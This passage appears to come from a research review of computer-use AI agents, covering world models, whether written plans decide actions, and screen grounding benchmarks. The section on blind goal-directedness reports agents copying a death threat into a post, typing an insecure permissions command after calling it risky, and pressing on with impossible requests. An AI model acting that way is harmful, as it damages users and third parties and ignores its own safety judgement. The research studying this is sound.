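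A year later, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar two-page test in *R-WoM*, and models scored much higher, from 77% to 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been close to chance in the earlier test, scored 81%. A newer version of the model might explain part of this increase, but the test had also changed. They took their examples from the middle of runs on both WebArena and OSWorld. As they define the task, the model also receives the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting, which may reveal what the agent expected to happen.

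Choosing between two possible next pages may not require much foresight. After a click on "Checkout", a payment form is a better guess than a list of search results, whatever the site. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) introduced a harder test, in which both pages can be reached from the same starting page by different actions. The model being tested describes what one of the actions will lead to, and a second model picks the matching page using only this description. GPT-4o's descriptions led to the right page 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Three models trained to predict the results of web actions scored between 70% and 81%. A fourth, trained on the same data as the best one but required to write out the next page's full accessibility tree, scored only 48%. GPT-4o's low score may also be partly due to how it wrote its descriptions, since Qwen3-8B, a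 small open model without any such training, scored 63%.

The same study measured how much predictions help a working agent. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks on a smaller version of WebArena when it chose a single action each turn. It completed 21.8% when it proposed five actions and picked one, and 28.5% when it also saw a trained model's prediction for each. So more than half of the improvement came from comparing actions without predictions, whereas Gu and colleagues found that ranking alone did little.

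Later predictors learned from far more data. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained one on about a million recorded sessions, and its predictions helped agents choose actions better than GPT-5's did. They also used it to generate practice sessions for training other agents, as *DynaWeb* (2026) does, since a mistaken order on a simulated website has no real consequences. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, predict the next screen in Microsoft Office programs, first as text and then as an image. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) argues that drawing the whole screen takes more computation than choosing an action requires, and predicts only the information about the future that the action changes. To simulate many steps, a predictor must also produce screens that it can use as starting points for further predictions. *GUI-CC* (2026)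 tests this ability because earlier evaluations had mostly scored single steps.

### When the screen is not enough

Even a predictor with a perfect model of the software will fail if the outcome depends on something not shown on the screen. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of situations in Android apps in which the screen and the next action are identical but the results differ. For example, what appears after "paste" depends on what the user copied earlier. A predictor given only the screen makes the same prediction in both situations, so it can't get both right.

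Three predictors got both right in 5% to 16% of pairs when they were also given the full session history, and in 70% to 89% when they were given the true hidden state instead. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out the phone's current state, not in predicting what would follow from it.

A stronger agent benefited modestly from a world model. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the world model raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 56.0% to 58.6%, and adding a component that recovers hidden state raised it to 60.6%. A newer model may already predict the effects of its actions when it reasons, in which case an external predictor would add less.

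Some agents also make poor use of a simulator when they have one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator they could call before acting. Many rarely called it, even when it would have improved their predictions, and larger or more capable models called it even less. Agents that did call it often simulated only one possible future, or overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning.

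### Where plans break down in complex tasks

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 desktop tasks into four levels by how much the agent must decide for itself. At the first level, the user spells out the operations. At the second, the user gives only a goal, and the agent plans under predictable conditions. The third adds surprises such as pop-ups, and the fourth requires the agent to break down a large goal and coordinate several programs. UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate screens, succeeded on 48%, 14%, 1% and 0% of tasks at the four levels. People succeeded on 96%, 75%, 65% and 60%.

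Chen and colleagues also read through failed runs and found that agents often produce reasonable high-level plans for simple tasks but miss details of the request. One agent, asked to delete only the YouTube entries from the browsing history, started deleting everything. In the most complex tasks, the plans themselves were flawed. Some agents never divided the task clearly and clicked around aimlessly. Others did things in the wrong order, such as filling in a form before reading the emails that the answers depended on, or starting a transaction before checking the wallet balance.

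The success rates alone don't show that planning was at fault, because an agent that fails half the time when the user dictates the steps will fail nearly every long task, however good its plan. The misordered steps are better evidence, since more accurate clicking would not have made the agent read the emails first. But they are illustrative cases that don't show how often each failure occurs, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

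### Made for this screen, or recalled?

Language models are trained on many tutorials and help pages, so a model can write "open Settings, choose Power, turn off screen dimming" without looking at the screen, and in familiar software it will often be right. A plausible plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked out what to do in its current situation. This concern underlies Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval.

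Mei and colleagues gave models a goal and the first screen, and asked for the complete procedure. Another model compared each answer with a procedure from a tutorial for the software. The answers matched in 50% to 65% of cases. Answers that didn't match could look sensible and still be impossible to carry out. In one example, the user asks the agent to insert a screenshot from the desktop at the cursor's position in a document. The agent loses the cursor's position and gets stuck when it relies on its general knowledge. When it has a tutorial, it uses the program's "Insert Image" command, which leaves the cursor in place.

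When the researchers supplied tutorials, the share of matching procedures rose to between 85% and 95%. Some of the increase may come from copying, since the reference procedures also came from tutorials. Still, the models could evidently produce the right procedure given the right information, so they failed without tutorials at least partly because they didn't know the particular program.

Mei and colleagues also compare these results with the models' better scores at predicting a single step, and conclude that the models struggle with longer sequences of steps. But some decline is inevitable, because single-step errors compound over a whole procedure.

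WebDreamer's trouble looking several steps ahead suggests recall more strongly. The model proposed actions that are common in such tasks but weren't available on the page it had just imagined. It seems to have relied more on the usual steps for the task than on the page. Agent S2's search for the renamed dimming option is evidence against recall, since the agent changed its plan when the expected label was missing. But it may have started with a recalled plan and repaired it, as a person would.

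Testers could better tell whether an agent worked out its plan from the screen or recalled it from memory by changing the software. They could rearrange the menus, or remove the usual button and leave another route visible. An agent that plans from the screen should use the remaining route, while one that recalls its plan should still call for the missing button. Testers could also ask for a plan before showing the screen and again afterwards. If the plan stays the same even though the screen rules out one of its steps, it came from memory.

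Results on unfamiliar software are harder to interpret, because a bad first plan may only show that the program is new to the agent. A person who had never used it couldn't list the right steps in advance either. A fairer test would let the agent explore the program or read a short manual first, then set a task that combines operations in a way the manual doesn't describe. ActionEngine's planner does something similar when it writes programs from a map of operations, but WebArena's shop, forum and software-project site closely resemble websites that any language model's training data will cover, so they are not unfamiliar software. Even a plan that plainly fits the screen might have no influence on what the agent clicks next.

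## Whether the stated plan decides the action

Computer-use agents write plans, but this alone doesn't show that they are planning, since Carlsmith's business-plan generator also writes plans and is not a planner. An agent that writes "I will click Save" and then clicks Save may be acting on its plan, or it may have chosen the click from the screen and the instruction alone. In the second case, deleting the sentence would not change the action.

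Researchers can test whether an agent's stated plan decides its action by comparing what the agent writes with what it does, or by altering what it wrote and seeing whether its action changes. Most work on agents that operate screens has used the first method.

### Right reasoning, wrong action

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between reasoning and action in agents that operate phones. In an execution gap, the agent's reasoning points to the correct action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the correct action although its reasoning points to a different one.

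One study checked whether agents' reasoning matched their actions, using recorded phone tasks in which every step has a reference action. The agent's action is easy to compare with the reference, but its reasoning is free text. An evaluator model trained to operate phones reads the reasoning alongside the screenshot and any history of earlier steps, then picks the action that the reasoning most probably implies. It needs the screenshot because a phrase like "the confirm button below" doesn't give the button's position. If the implied action matches the reference but the agent's own action does not, the step has an execution gap. If only the agent's action matches, the step has a reasoning gap.

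The table gives the percentage of steps with each gap for five of the six models on three sets of tasks. The execution gap comes first in each pair.

| Model (billions of parameters) | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI (8) | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS, supervised version (7) | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7) | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
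| GUI-Owl (7) | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl (32) | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

Execution gaps were the more common kind in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task set. They were largest on CAGUI, which uses Chinese apps, for models that had not trained on such apps. AgentCPM-GUI, which had trained on them, showed the opposite pattern. Dong and colleagues think it learned shortcuts, which are actions it takes on familiar screens regardless of what it has just written.

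Larger models did somewhat better. The researchers tested UI-TARS at 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and report that both gaps shrank with size. But they also report an execution gap above 10% for the largest models, which is inconsistent with the 9% they give for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The larger GUI-Owl model had a smaller execution gap on two of the task sets and a bigger one on the third.

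These figures are rough. The evaluator agreed with human markers on 77% to 94% of the steps they checked, so its errors are about as common as the gaps it measures. An execution gap can also be a click aimed at the right button that missed, in which case the plan did govern the action. Some reasoning gaps are trivial. In one example, an agent wrote that it would click the back button in the corner of the New York Times app, then pressed the phone's own back key. The step counts as a reasoning gap because the key was the reference action, though either would probably have taken the agent back.

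### Keeping the plan and repairing the action

In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to close execution gaps through training. Reinforcement learning often applies a single score to every word of a model's response. If the model correctly plans to tap the "+" button but then launches an app, training discourages the correct plan along with the wrong action.

Their method looks for responses in which the plan matches the reference action but the agent's action matches neither the reference nor the plan. By "plan" they mean only the next action the agent intends, which a program extracts from the last four sentences of its reasoning. The training algorithm gives each response an advantage $A$, which is positive if the response scored above the average for its prompt and negative if it scored below. On the words of a correct plan, PACT replaces this with

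$$\tilde{A} = \max(A, 0)$$

so a wrong action no longer counts against the plan that preceded it. PACT then keeps the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it, attaches the correct action, and trains the model to prefer this action to the one it took.

The baseline was the same 9-billion-parameter model, trained without these two changes. PACT raised success on AndroidWorld from 60.3% to 69.0% (ten more tasks), and a desktop version raised success on OSWorld from 40.9% to 44.2% (twelve more tasks). On AndroidControl, the action agreed with the plan on 89.7% of steps, up from 83.7%, counting only steps where a program could compare the two.

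Another version trained the model to correct every wrong action, whether or not the plan was sound. The model got slightly more actions right than the baseline when given only the overall goal of each AndroidControl task, but agreement between plan and action fell to 80.0%. An agent can therefore get better at acting while following its written reasoning less.

Cai and colleagues also collected 30 screens on which the baseline, without any interference, had stated a valid plan and then contradicted it. In 17, the agent typed text too early, skipping a selection or another required step. Eight involved a conflict between tapping and launching an app, two involved scrolling the wrong way, one involved a conflict between tapping and waiting, and one involved a conflict between swiping and tapping. The remaining screen had an ambiguous reference action. The baseline fails on all 30 because the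 researchers selected only screens where it had failed. PACT produced a correct plan and a valid, matching action on 19, compared with 13 for a version that repaired actions but did not protect plans.

None of the main categories is a tap that landed slightly off target. Across AndroidControl, 1,279 of the baseline's 1,339 mismatches likewise involved the wrong type of action or the wrong direction. Some of these mismatches won't be real, because the program that counted them relies on keywords and can mistake a mention of an app's "Home" tab for a plan to press the phone's home key. Still, inaccurate taps explain few of them. More accurate tapping would not help an agent that plans to close a pop-up and then starts typing.

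### Pursuing a goal regardless

In *PACT*, the reasoning was right about the next step. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where an agent should have changed course or stopped. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on OSWorld's desktop. In a third of them, a harmless instruction leads to something harmful, such as a file containing a threat. Another third leave out details the agent needs, and the rest ask for something contradictory or impossible, such as a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago.

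A model judged whether each agent showed "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. Its verdicts matched those of human markers about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, showed this tendency on 80.8% of tasks on average, from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They fully carried out the undesired action on 41.3%. The test included only tasks that reliably provoked the behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

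Shayegani and colleagues describe a common pattern, "execution-first bias", in which the agent considers how to act but not whether it should. In one task, the agent had to copy the contents of a file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contained a death threat. GPT-4.1 quoted the threat in its reasoning, then worked out where to click and which keys would copy the text. Its actions matched its plan, but the plan took no account of what the text meant.

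In a "thought–action disconnect", the agent writes that an action is risky and takes it anyway. In one example, a user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. The model o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and named a safer setting. It then wrote that, if the user still wanted the original setting, the next step was to run the command, and it typed the insecure command. The command followed from that last sentence, so the written plan did influence the action even though the warning had no effect.

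Such cases are also a small part of the total. The researchers read through the runs of three models and found 213 with blind goal-directedness. In 186 of these, the agent never recognised the problem. In the other 27 it did, but sometimes argued that it should continue because the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, wrote that it should go ahead as requested, and acted on that poor reasoning.

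Most of these agents acted on plans that left out something important, so the 80.8% does not measure how often plans fail to control actions. Pressing on towards a goal when it should stop does not make a system less of a planner in Carlsmith's sense. If anything, the result counts against the hope that such agents are too aimless to be dangerous.

### Agreement without control

An agent's action may match its written plan without being influenced by it, because the same screen and instruction could have produced both. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) offers one way to check, by comparing phone agents with and without reasoning. Given only the overall task, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the right action on 40.8% of AndroidControl steps, and the version that reasons first did so on 42.6%. Given an instruction for the current step instead, the version without reasoning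 scored 64.8%. Text could evidently influence the model's actions, but the model's own reasoning added little.

Similar results appear outside computer use. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs after calculating a value for each. Its calculations favored the right option 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that this gap between knowing and doing is the main source of error for every strong system it tested. It traces the gap to several causes, including distraction by irrelevant cues and choosing the next subgoal poorly. One model read the state of a text-based household game almost perfectly. Stating the next subgoal raised its score by 16 points, which adding more facts could not do.

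### A bad report or a missing plan?

All of this assumes that the written reasoning is the agent's plan. It may instead be an incomplete report of a process inside the model. If so, a mismatch between the reasoning and the action shows only that the report was wrong. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a planner to write anything down.

Models' explanations of their answers can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning as if the models had written them. The hints changed the answers, but the models did not mention the hints when the researchers asked about the change.

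In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent settles on its next move. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could find the sentence that committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the reasoning therefore came after the point where the model, if interrupted, would already have chosen the same move.

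A model can lean towards an action before stating it and still depend on what it has written so far. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move that matched that reasoning, and 13% to 17% on the move it had originally made. Adding one sentence saying that its second choice was correct switched its preference every time when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preference in under 10% of cases.

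Which part of the text affects the action may vary. After two small models had finished planning whether to move a file, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) edited what they had written about the file's state. The edit made the alternative command somewhat more likely but changed whether the model moved the file in only one case. This is consistent with the models relying on their conclusion and no longer on the facts behind it.

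The idea that the written plan misreports the agent's actual plan is most plausible for reasoning gaps, where the agent keeps choosing correctly while writing something else. Its choices must come from somewhere, though the source could be a memorised shortcut rather than a hidden plan. The idea is less plausible for execution gaps. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the baseline planned to tap a "+" button in Pinterest, then gave the command to launch an app. A hidden plan could explain this only if it were worse than the written one. Habit is a simpler explanation, since this was the first step of the task, when launching an app is often right.

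Anyone who defends these agents by replying that the written plan is an unreliable report when it disagrees with the action must also accept that the plan is weak evidence of planning when it agrees.

### Changing the plan text

Altering the plan tests its influence more directly, and researchers have done this with agents that work in text. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested a model in a household game by inserting a plausible but wrong argument for one of two actions where the model's own reasoning would go. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time before it was trained to judge actions, and 28.25% of the time afterward. The trained model is better because it depends less on the text, so following every written plan is not a sign of good planning.

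Plans given to an agent also affect its results. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents under eight variations of a plan. Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Adding sensible extra stages early on could also lower performance, particularly when they didn't fit how the model tended to solve problems. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training.

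Deleting reasoning is a less reliable test because it can change decisions by disturbing the format. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. After allowing for the effect of format, the content still had a modest influence.

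Some screen agents are designed so that the plan at least partly determines the action. ActionEngine turns its plan into a program and runs it, and Agent S2's worker gets its subgoals from the manager's list. When one model both reasons and acts, the influence of its written reasoning on its actions has to be measured, and there is little direct evidence. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) changed what screen agents saw and how they expressed their actions, but did not change their plans.

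Cai and colleagues came closer to testing whether the plan decides the action. On 23 screens where the baseline had stated a valid next step but launched an app instead, they gave each version of the model the baseline's exact reasoning and let it generate only the action. The PACT version chose correctly on all 23. The baseline, which had originally failed on all of them, chose correctly on 13, so some of its errors did not recur even with the same reasoning. The test shows that training can make a model carry out a plan it used to contradict. It doesn't show that the plan caused the action, because each model also had an instruction for the current step and could have followed that.

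A stronger test would replace the plan with a different but equally good one. In the household budget example, a tester could stop the agent before it saves the file and change "press Ctrl+S" to "open the File menu and choose Save". Both work, so the instruction and the screen give no reason to prefer either. If the agent opens the menu, it is acting on the text, whereas pressing Ctrl+S anyway would mean the text did not decide the action. As a control, the tester could reword the original plan without changing its meaning, which should make no difference. Replacing the plan with filler of the same length would show how much of any change comes from altering the text at all.

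No published experiment appears to have done this with a screen agent. The comparisons of single steps also don't show whether a plan written at the start still determines the thirtieth action. To test that, a researcher would have to change a late subgoal in the written plan and see whether the agent acts differently when it gets there. An agent that ignored the change might still be following a plan it never wrote down, but the written plan couldn't be used to predict what it would do.

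## From an intended action to the right click

After an agent decides what to click, it has to find the target on the screen. This step is called grounding. Suppose the agent writes "click the blue 'Open' button". The harness gives this sentence and the latest screenshot to a model, which returns a point such as (1204, 688), measured in pixels from the top left corner. The harness then moves the pointer there and clicks. Only actions aimed at a particular place on the screen need grounding, since a keyboard shortcut such as Ctrl+S works wherever the pointer is.

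To measure grounding on its own, researchers give a model a screenshot and an instruction, and the model answers with a point to click. The answer is a hit if the point lies inside a box drawn around the correct element, a rule that *DRS-GUI* (2026) describes as standard practice. All misses score the same, however far they are from the box.

### Lists, marks and coordinates

The browser agent SeeAct described its next action in words and then picked the target from a short list of elements in the page's code. The harness already has the location of each listed element, so an agent that works this way can't click slightly off its target, though it can still choose the wrong element.

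The list has to be complete, but often it isn't. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million leading websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, such as form fields without labels. Page code can also use ten times as many tokens as a picture of the same page. On a desktop, the agent must wait for the computer to build the accessibility tree, which took 3 to 26 seconds when Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang measured it in *OSWorld-Human*.

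Another method draws a numbered mark on every element in the screenshot, and the model selects one by its number. The model can then use the picture as well as the list, but other software must find the elements first. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 on one task from each of nine applications. The spreadsheet task took 14 steps with screenshots alone, reached the 50-step limit when the agent also got the accessibility tree, and took 10 steps with the tree and the marks. In the Chrome task, the marks increased the number of steps from 8 to 17. One task per application is too few to rank the methods, but the best method clearly varies.

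A model can also write the coordinates directly. This requires only a screenshot, and it lets the agent click on things that aren't in any list, such as a spot on a drawing canvas. General models were very bad at this in 2024. GPT-4o hit the target 18.3% of the time on ScreenSpot, a set of 1,272 instructions for ordinary phone, desktop and web screens.

Gou and colleagues therefore trained a separate grounding model, UGround, that only turns descriptions into coordinates. On ScreenSpot, GPT-4o read the instruction and described the target, then UGround located it. Together they hit 81.4% of targets, so GPT-4o could usually describe the right element even though it could not give its position. GPT-4o didn't have to plan much, since a ScreenSpot instruction such as "close" already implies a single click. UGround hit only 73.3% when it worked from the original instructions. GPT-4o's descriptions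 evidently made the targets easier to find, so a grounding score depends partly on how well the planner describes the target.

### A miss of three pixels

UGround answers in pixels. Other models use normalised coordinates, which run along a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. The harness converts them:

$$x = \frac{x'}{1000} \times W, \qquad y = \frac{y'}{1000} \times H$$

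Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the model's numbers, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the screen in pixels.

For example, a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels might show an icon 16 pixels square, spanning 3010 to 3026 horizontally and 84 to 100 vertically. The model outputs (783, 42). The harness computes $0.783 \times 3840 \approx 3007$ and $0.042 \times 2160 \approx 91$, and clicks there. The height is right, but the click lands three pixels to the left of the icon. A horizontal coordinate of 784 would have given 3011, just inside the icon. Each unit on the model's scale covers almost four pixels, so the icon is about four units wide.

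Harnesses often make this harder by shrinking large screenshots before the model sees them. *Bel* (2026), a method for choosing among an agent's possible actions, limits the longest side to 1,568 pixels on its hardest grounding test. At that size, the icon is less than seven pixels wide. If the model gives coordinates in the shrunken image, the harness has to multiply them by about 2.45. If it doesn't, the click will land a third of the way across the screen instead of nearly four fifths, however well the model planned the action and located the icon.

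Professional software is full of small targets. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-size screenshot, from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software marked the targets. The average target fills 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2% in ScreenSpot. The best model tested, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o hit 0.8%.

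OS-Atlas did much better on a second try, hitting 40.2% of targets when the researchers cropped the area around its first guess and ran it again. This works only if the first guess is roughly right, so they also had GPT-4o suggest where to search, based on how programs usually arrange their controls. A "new" button, for instance, is usually near a "delete" button. GPT-4o could hit almost no targets itself, but with its suggestions OS-Atlas hit 48.1%.

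### Learning to point

Gou and colleagues trained UGround by supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. Web pages make these answers easy to collect because their code gives the exact position of every element in a screenshot. The researchers automatically generated descriptions for most of their 10 million elements. Some describe an element's appearance ("red icon labeled 'UNIQLO'"), others its position or function. The correct answer was always the element's centre.

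But a click near the edge of a button works as well as a click in the middle. Supervised training penalises the model for it anyway. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GTA1*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their model makes several attempts at the same target, and attempt $n$, at the point $(x_n, y_n)$, earns a reward of

$$r_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (x_n, y_n) \text{ is inside the target's box} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

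The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts hit. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight attempts miss, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that target.

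The boxes have to be accurate, because training on a misplaced box rewards the wrong click. Animations and slow loading can misalign a recorded box with the picture, so Yang and colleagues ran a program that detects elements visually and discarded examples where the recorded box barely overlapped the program's boxes.

Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Also rewarding it for drawing the target's whole box lowered the score to 42.2%, and requiring it to reason in writing before answering lowered it to 46.9%. Finding a button in a screenshot seems to depend much more on perception than on reasoning. Reasoning did raise success from 39% to 44% on AndroidWorld's live phone tasks, but there the model also had to consider the overall task and its earlier actions.

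Reinforcement learning can also work with few examples. *GUI-C²* (2026) reached 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,624 examples. That is far fewer than UGround's 10 million, although newer models are also better at interpreting screens before this training begins.

### ScreenSpot-Pro from 2025 to 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of the same name scored 92.7% without tools. The table lists this score with earlier results.

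| Reported | Model | Targets hit (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 | Li and colleagues |
| 2025 | Operator | 36.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 61.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| 2025 | GTA1-32B | 63.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 | OpenAI |
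| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 | OpenAI |

The general models at the bottom of the table now point more accurately than most of the specialists. Smaller models have improved too, partly through better ways of taking the second look. *MHVF* (2026) lists 80.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model that zooms in and 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with successive crops. *GroundAnything* (2026), a model built to locate things quickly in all kinds of pictures, scores 76.0%.

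Unlabeled icons have always been the hardest targets. In early 2025, the model OS-Atlas hit 28.1% of targets with text and 4.0% of icons. Li and colleagues suggest this is because professional programs use icons with special meanings that rarely appear in the web data used to train models. Size also seems to matter, since models hit more icons when they inspect the screen more closely. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), Qwen3-VL hit 35.8% of icons in office programs from a single view and 67.9% when it examined promising regions before clicking.

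These gains matter more over a whole task than for a single click. If misses are independent, an agent that hits 18.9% of its targets will hit three in a row less than 1% of the time, while one that hits 92.7% will do so about 80% of the time. Fewer misses also make other faults easier to see. *OSWorld2.0*, a 2026 benchmark of long tasks, finds that current agents lose track of constraints and skip checks "rather than stumbling on basic GUI control".

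### Two agents with separate grounding

In Agent S2, a manager rewrites the plan after every subgoal, and a worker chooses among three ways of grounding an action. One is a visual model that takes a description and returns a point on the screen. The other two handle tasks that visual models did poorly in 2025.

Selecting a passage of text requires a click exactly at the edge of a word, so the worker gives the passage's first and last words to a text-recognition program, which locates them. For spreadsheets, the worker writes a list of cells and their new contents, and a program fills them in. In the household budget example, it would write that D7 should contain 450 instead of clicking on the cell. The worker can also switch methods partway through a task. In one run, it tried to select a paragraph with the visual model, saw that this had failed, and used text recognition instead.

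Agashe and colleagues compared this mixture with the visual model alone on 65 OSWorld tasks. The mixture raised success from 27.7% to 30.8% (two more tasks) with a limit of 15 steps, and from 33.8% to 38.5% (three more tasks) with a limit of 50. They also found that small specialist models worked better as the visual part than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger general model.

To choose each action, GTA1 uses a planner, such as OpenAI's o3, to propose several candidates and a judge to pick one. If the action needs a position on the screen, the grounding model supplies it. With a limit of 100 steps, proposing eight actions instead of one raised the success rate on OSWorld from 43.4% to 45.2%.

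Because the planner and the grounding model are separate, Yang and colleagues could replace either. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the agent with o3 and the 7-billion-parameter grounding model completed 53.1% of tasks. A 32-billion-parameter grounding model, which scores 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, raised this to 55.4%. Keeping the smaller grounding model and replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised it to 61.0%. By this stage, the agent had more to gain from better decisions than from more accurate clicks. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of better decisions, though, since GPT-5 also did the judging and may have written clearer descriptions. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, neither replacement changed the score by more than about three points.

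### The same wrong click, again and again

An agent can recover from a missed click by trying something else, since the next screenshot usually shows that nothing happened. However, Abhyankar and colleagues found that agents often don't try anything else.

*OSWorld-Human* tested GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks. In one, GTA1 had to open a folder in Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The planner correctly wrote "Click the blue 'Open' button", but the grounding model gave the wrong coordinates. The planner repeated its instruction, the grounding model missed again, and the run failed after 100 steps. The paper found this pattern in 23% of GTA1's failures, which is at most nine tasks.

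The group's conference slides show the same loop in an agent that also reviews each action. The review step outputs "Wrong click location", the planner generates an instruction to open the blue folder, the grounding model returns the point (20, 25), and the cycle repeats. Abhyankar and colleagues found that in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps, agents spent 66% of their steps looping. The slides do not break this figure down by cause, so some loops may have started for reasons other than bad coordinates.

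The repetition happens because the grounding model receives the current screenshot and the description, but not the history, so it has no record of having just missed. If the screen and the wording stay the same, it will tend to return the same point. GTA1's grounding model also seems unable to report that it can't find something. On OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, it scored zero on the items where the right response is to refuse. Its training rewards points that land inside a box but doesn't reward refusals.

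The first missed click is a failure of grounding, but by the tenth it is a failure of planning. By then the planner has received nine screenshots showing that its instruction did not work, and it could have described the button differently, used the keyboard or looked for a menu. A person whose pointer kept landing in the wrong place would try one of these fairly soon. The original plan was sound, but the agent failed to replan when the plan stopped working, and under Carlsmith's condition that counts against it much more than the missed clicks do.

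The planner doesn't control the pointer directly, so it can correct the aim only by changing its description of the target. It may lack the information that the same description will produce the same click. Agent S2's worker can refine its descriptions or switch to another grounding method, and a harness could block repeats of a click that changed nothing. These remedies would break the loop without improving the original plan or the grounding model's accuracy.

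### Missing, misreading and acting too late

An agent can aim accurately and still click the wrong thing. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to delete a file or folder. The method that simply takes a second look misreads the screen and picks a file tab in a Visual Studio Code window in the background, instead of the right button in the file manager in front. The hit rule scores this the same as the icon missed by three pixels, although larger buttons would fix only the near miss.

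Misreading can also happen before grounding begins. If the planner mistakes the electricity row of the household budget for the rent row, it will specify D8, and even a perfect grounding model will click D8. Agent S2's spreadsheet method would also enter 450 in the wrong cell. Experiments with oracle grounding give the agent the exact position of whatever it describes, which prevents misses but not this kind of misreading.

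Mistaking one row for another is no worse than the stock trader's false belief, but an agent that regularly misreads what is open, selected or already filled in may not meet the planning condition.

An agent can also read the screen correctly, aim at the right point and still miss because the target has moved. Suppose a button 200 pixels wide slides across the screen at 20 pixels per second. The agent aims at its centre, which is 100 pixels from either edge, so it has to click within five seconds of the screenshot. The agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed took 20 to 30 seconds per step, during which the button would move at least 400 pixels.

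Grounding and clicking account for very little of this delay. In GTA1, proposing and judging actions took 97% of the time, and grounding took less than 2%. The more carefully an agent deliberates, the older its screenshot is when it acts. The delay also grows during a run because most agents reread their whole history at every step. Late steps can take three times as long as early ones.

The click therefore misses because of the delay in the loop, not because of a flaw in the plan. The same plan and coordinates would have worked if the harness had clicked at once or the button had stayed still. A person reaching for a moving button watches it and corrects their hand on the way, which an agent that takes one picture per action can't do. Faster models shorten the delay. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But each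 click still relies on a picture taken before the model started thinking.

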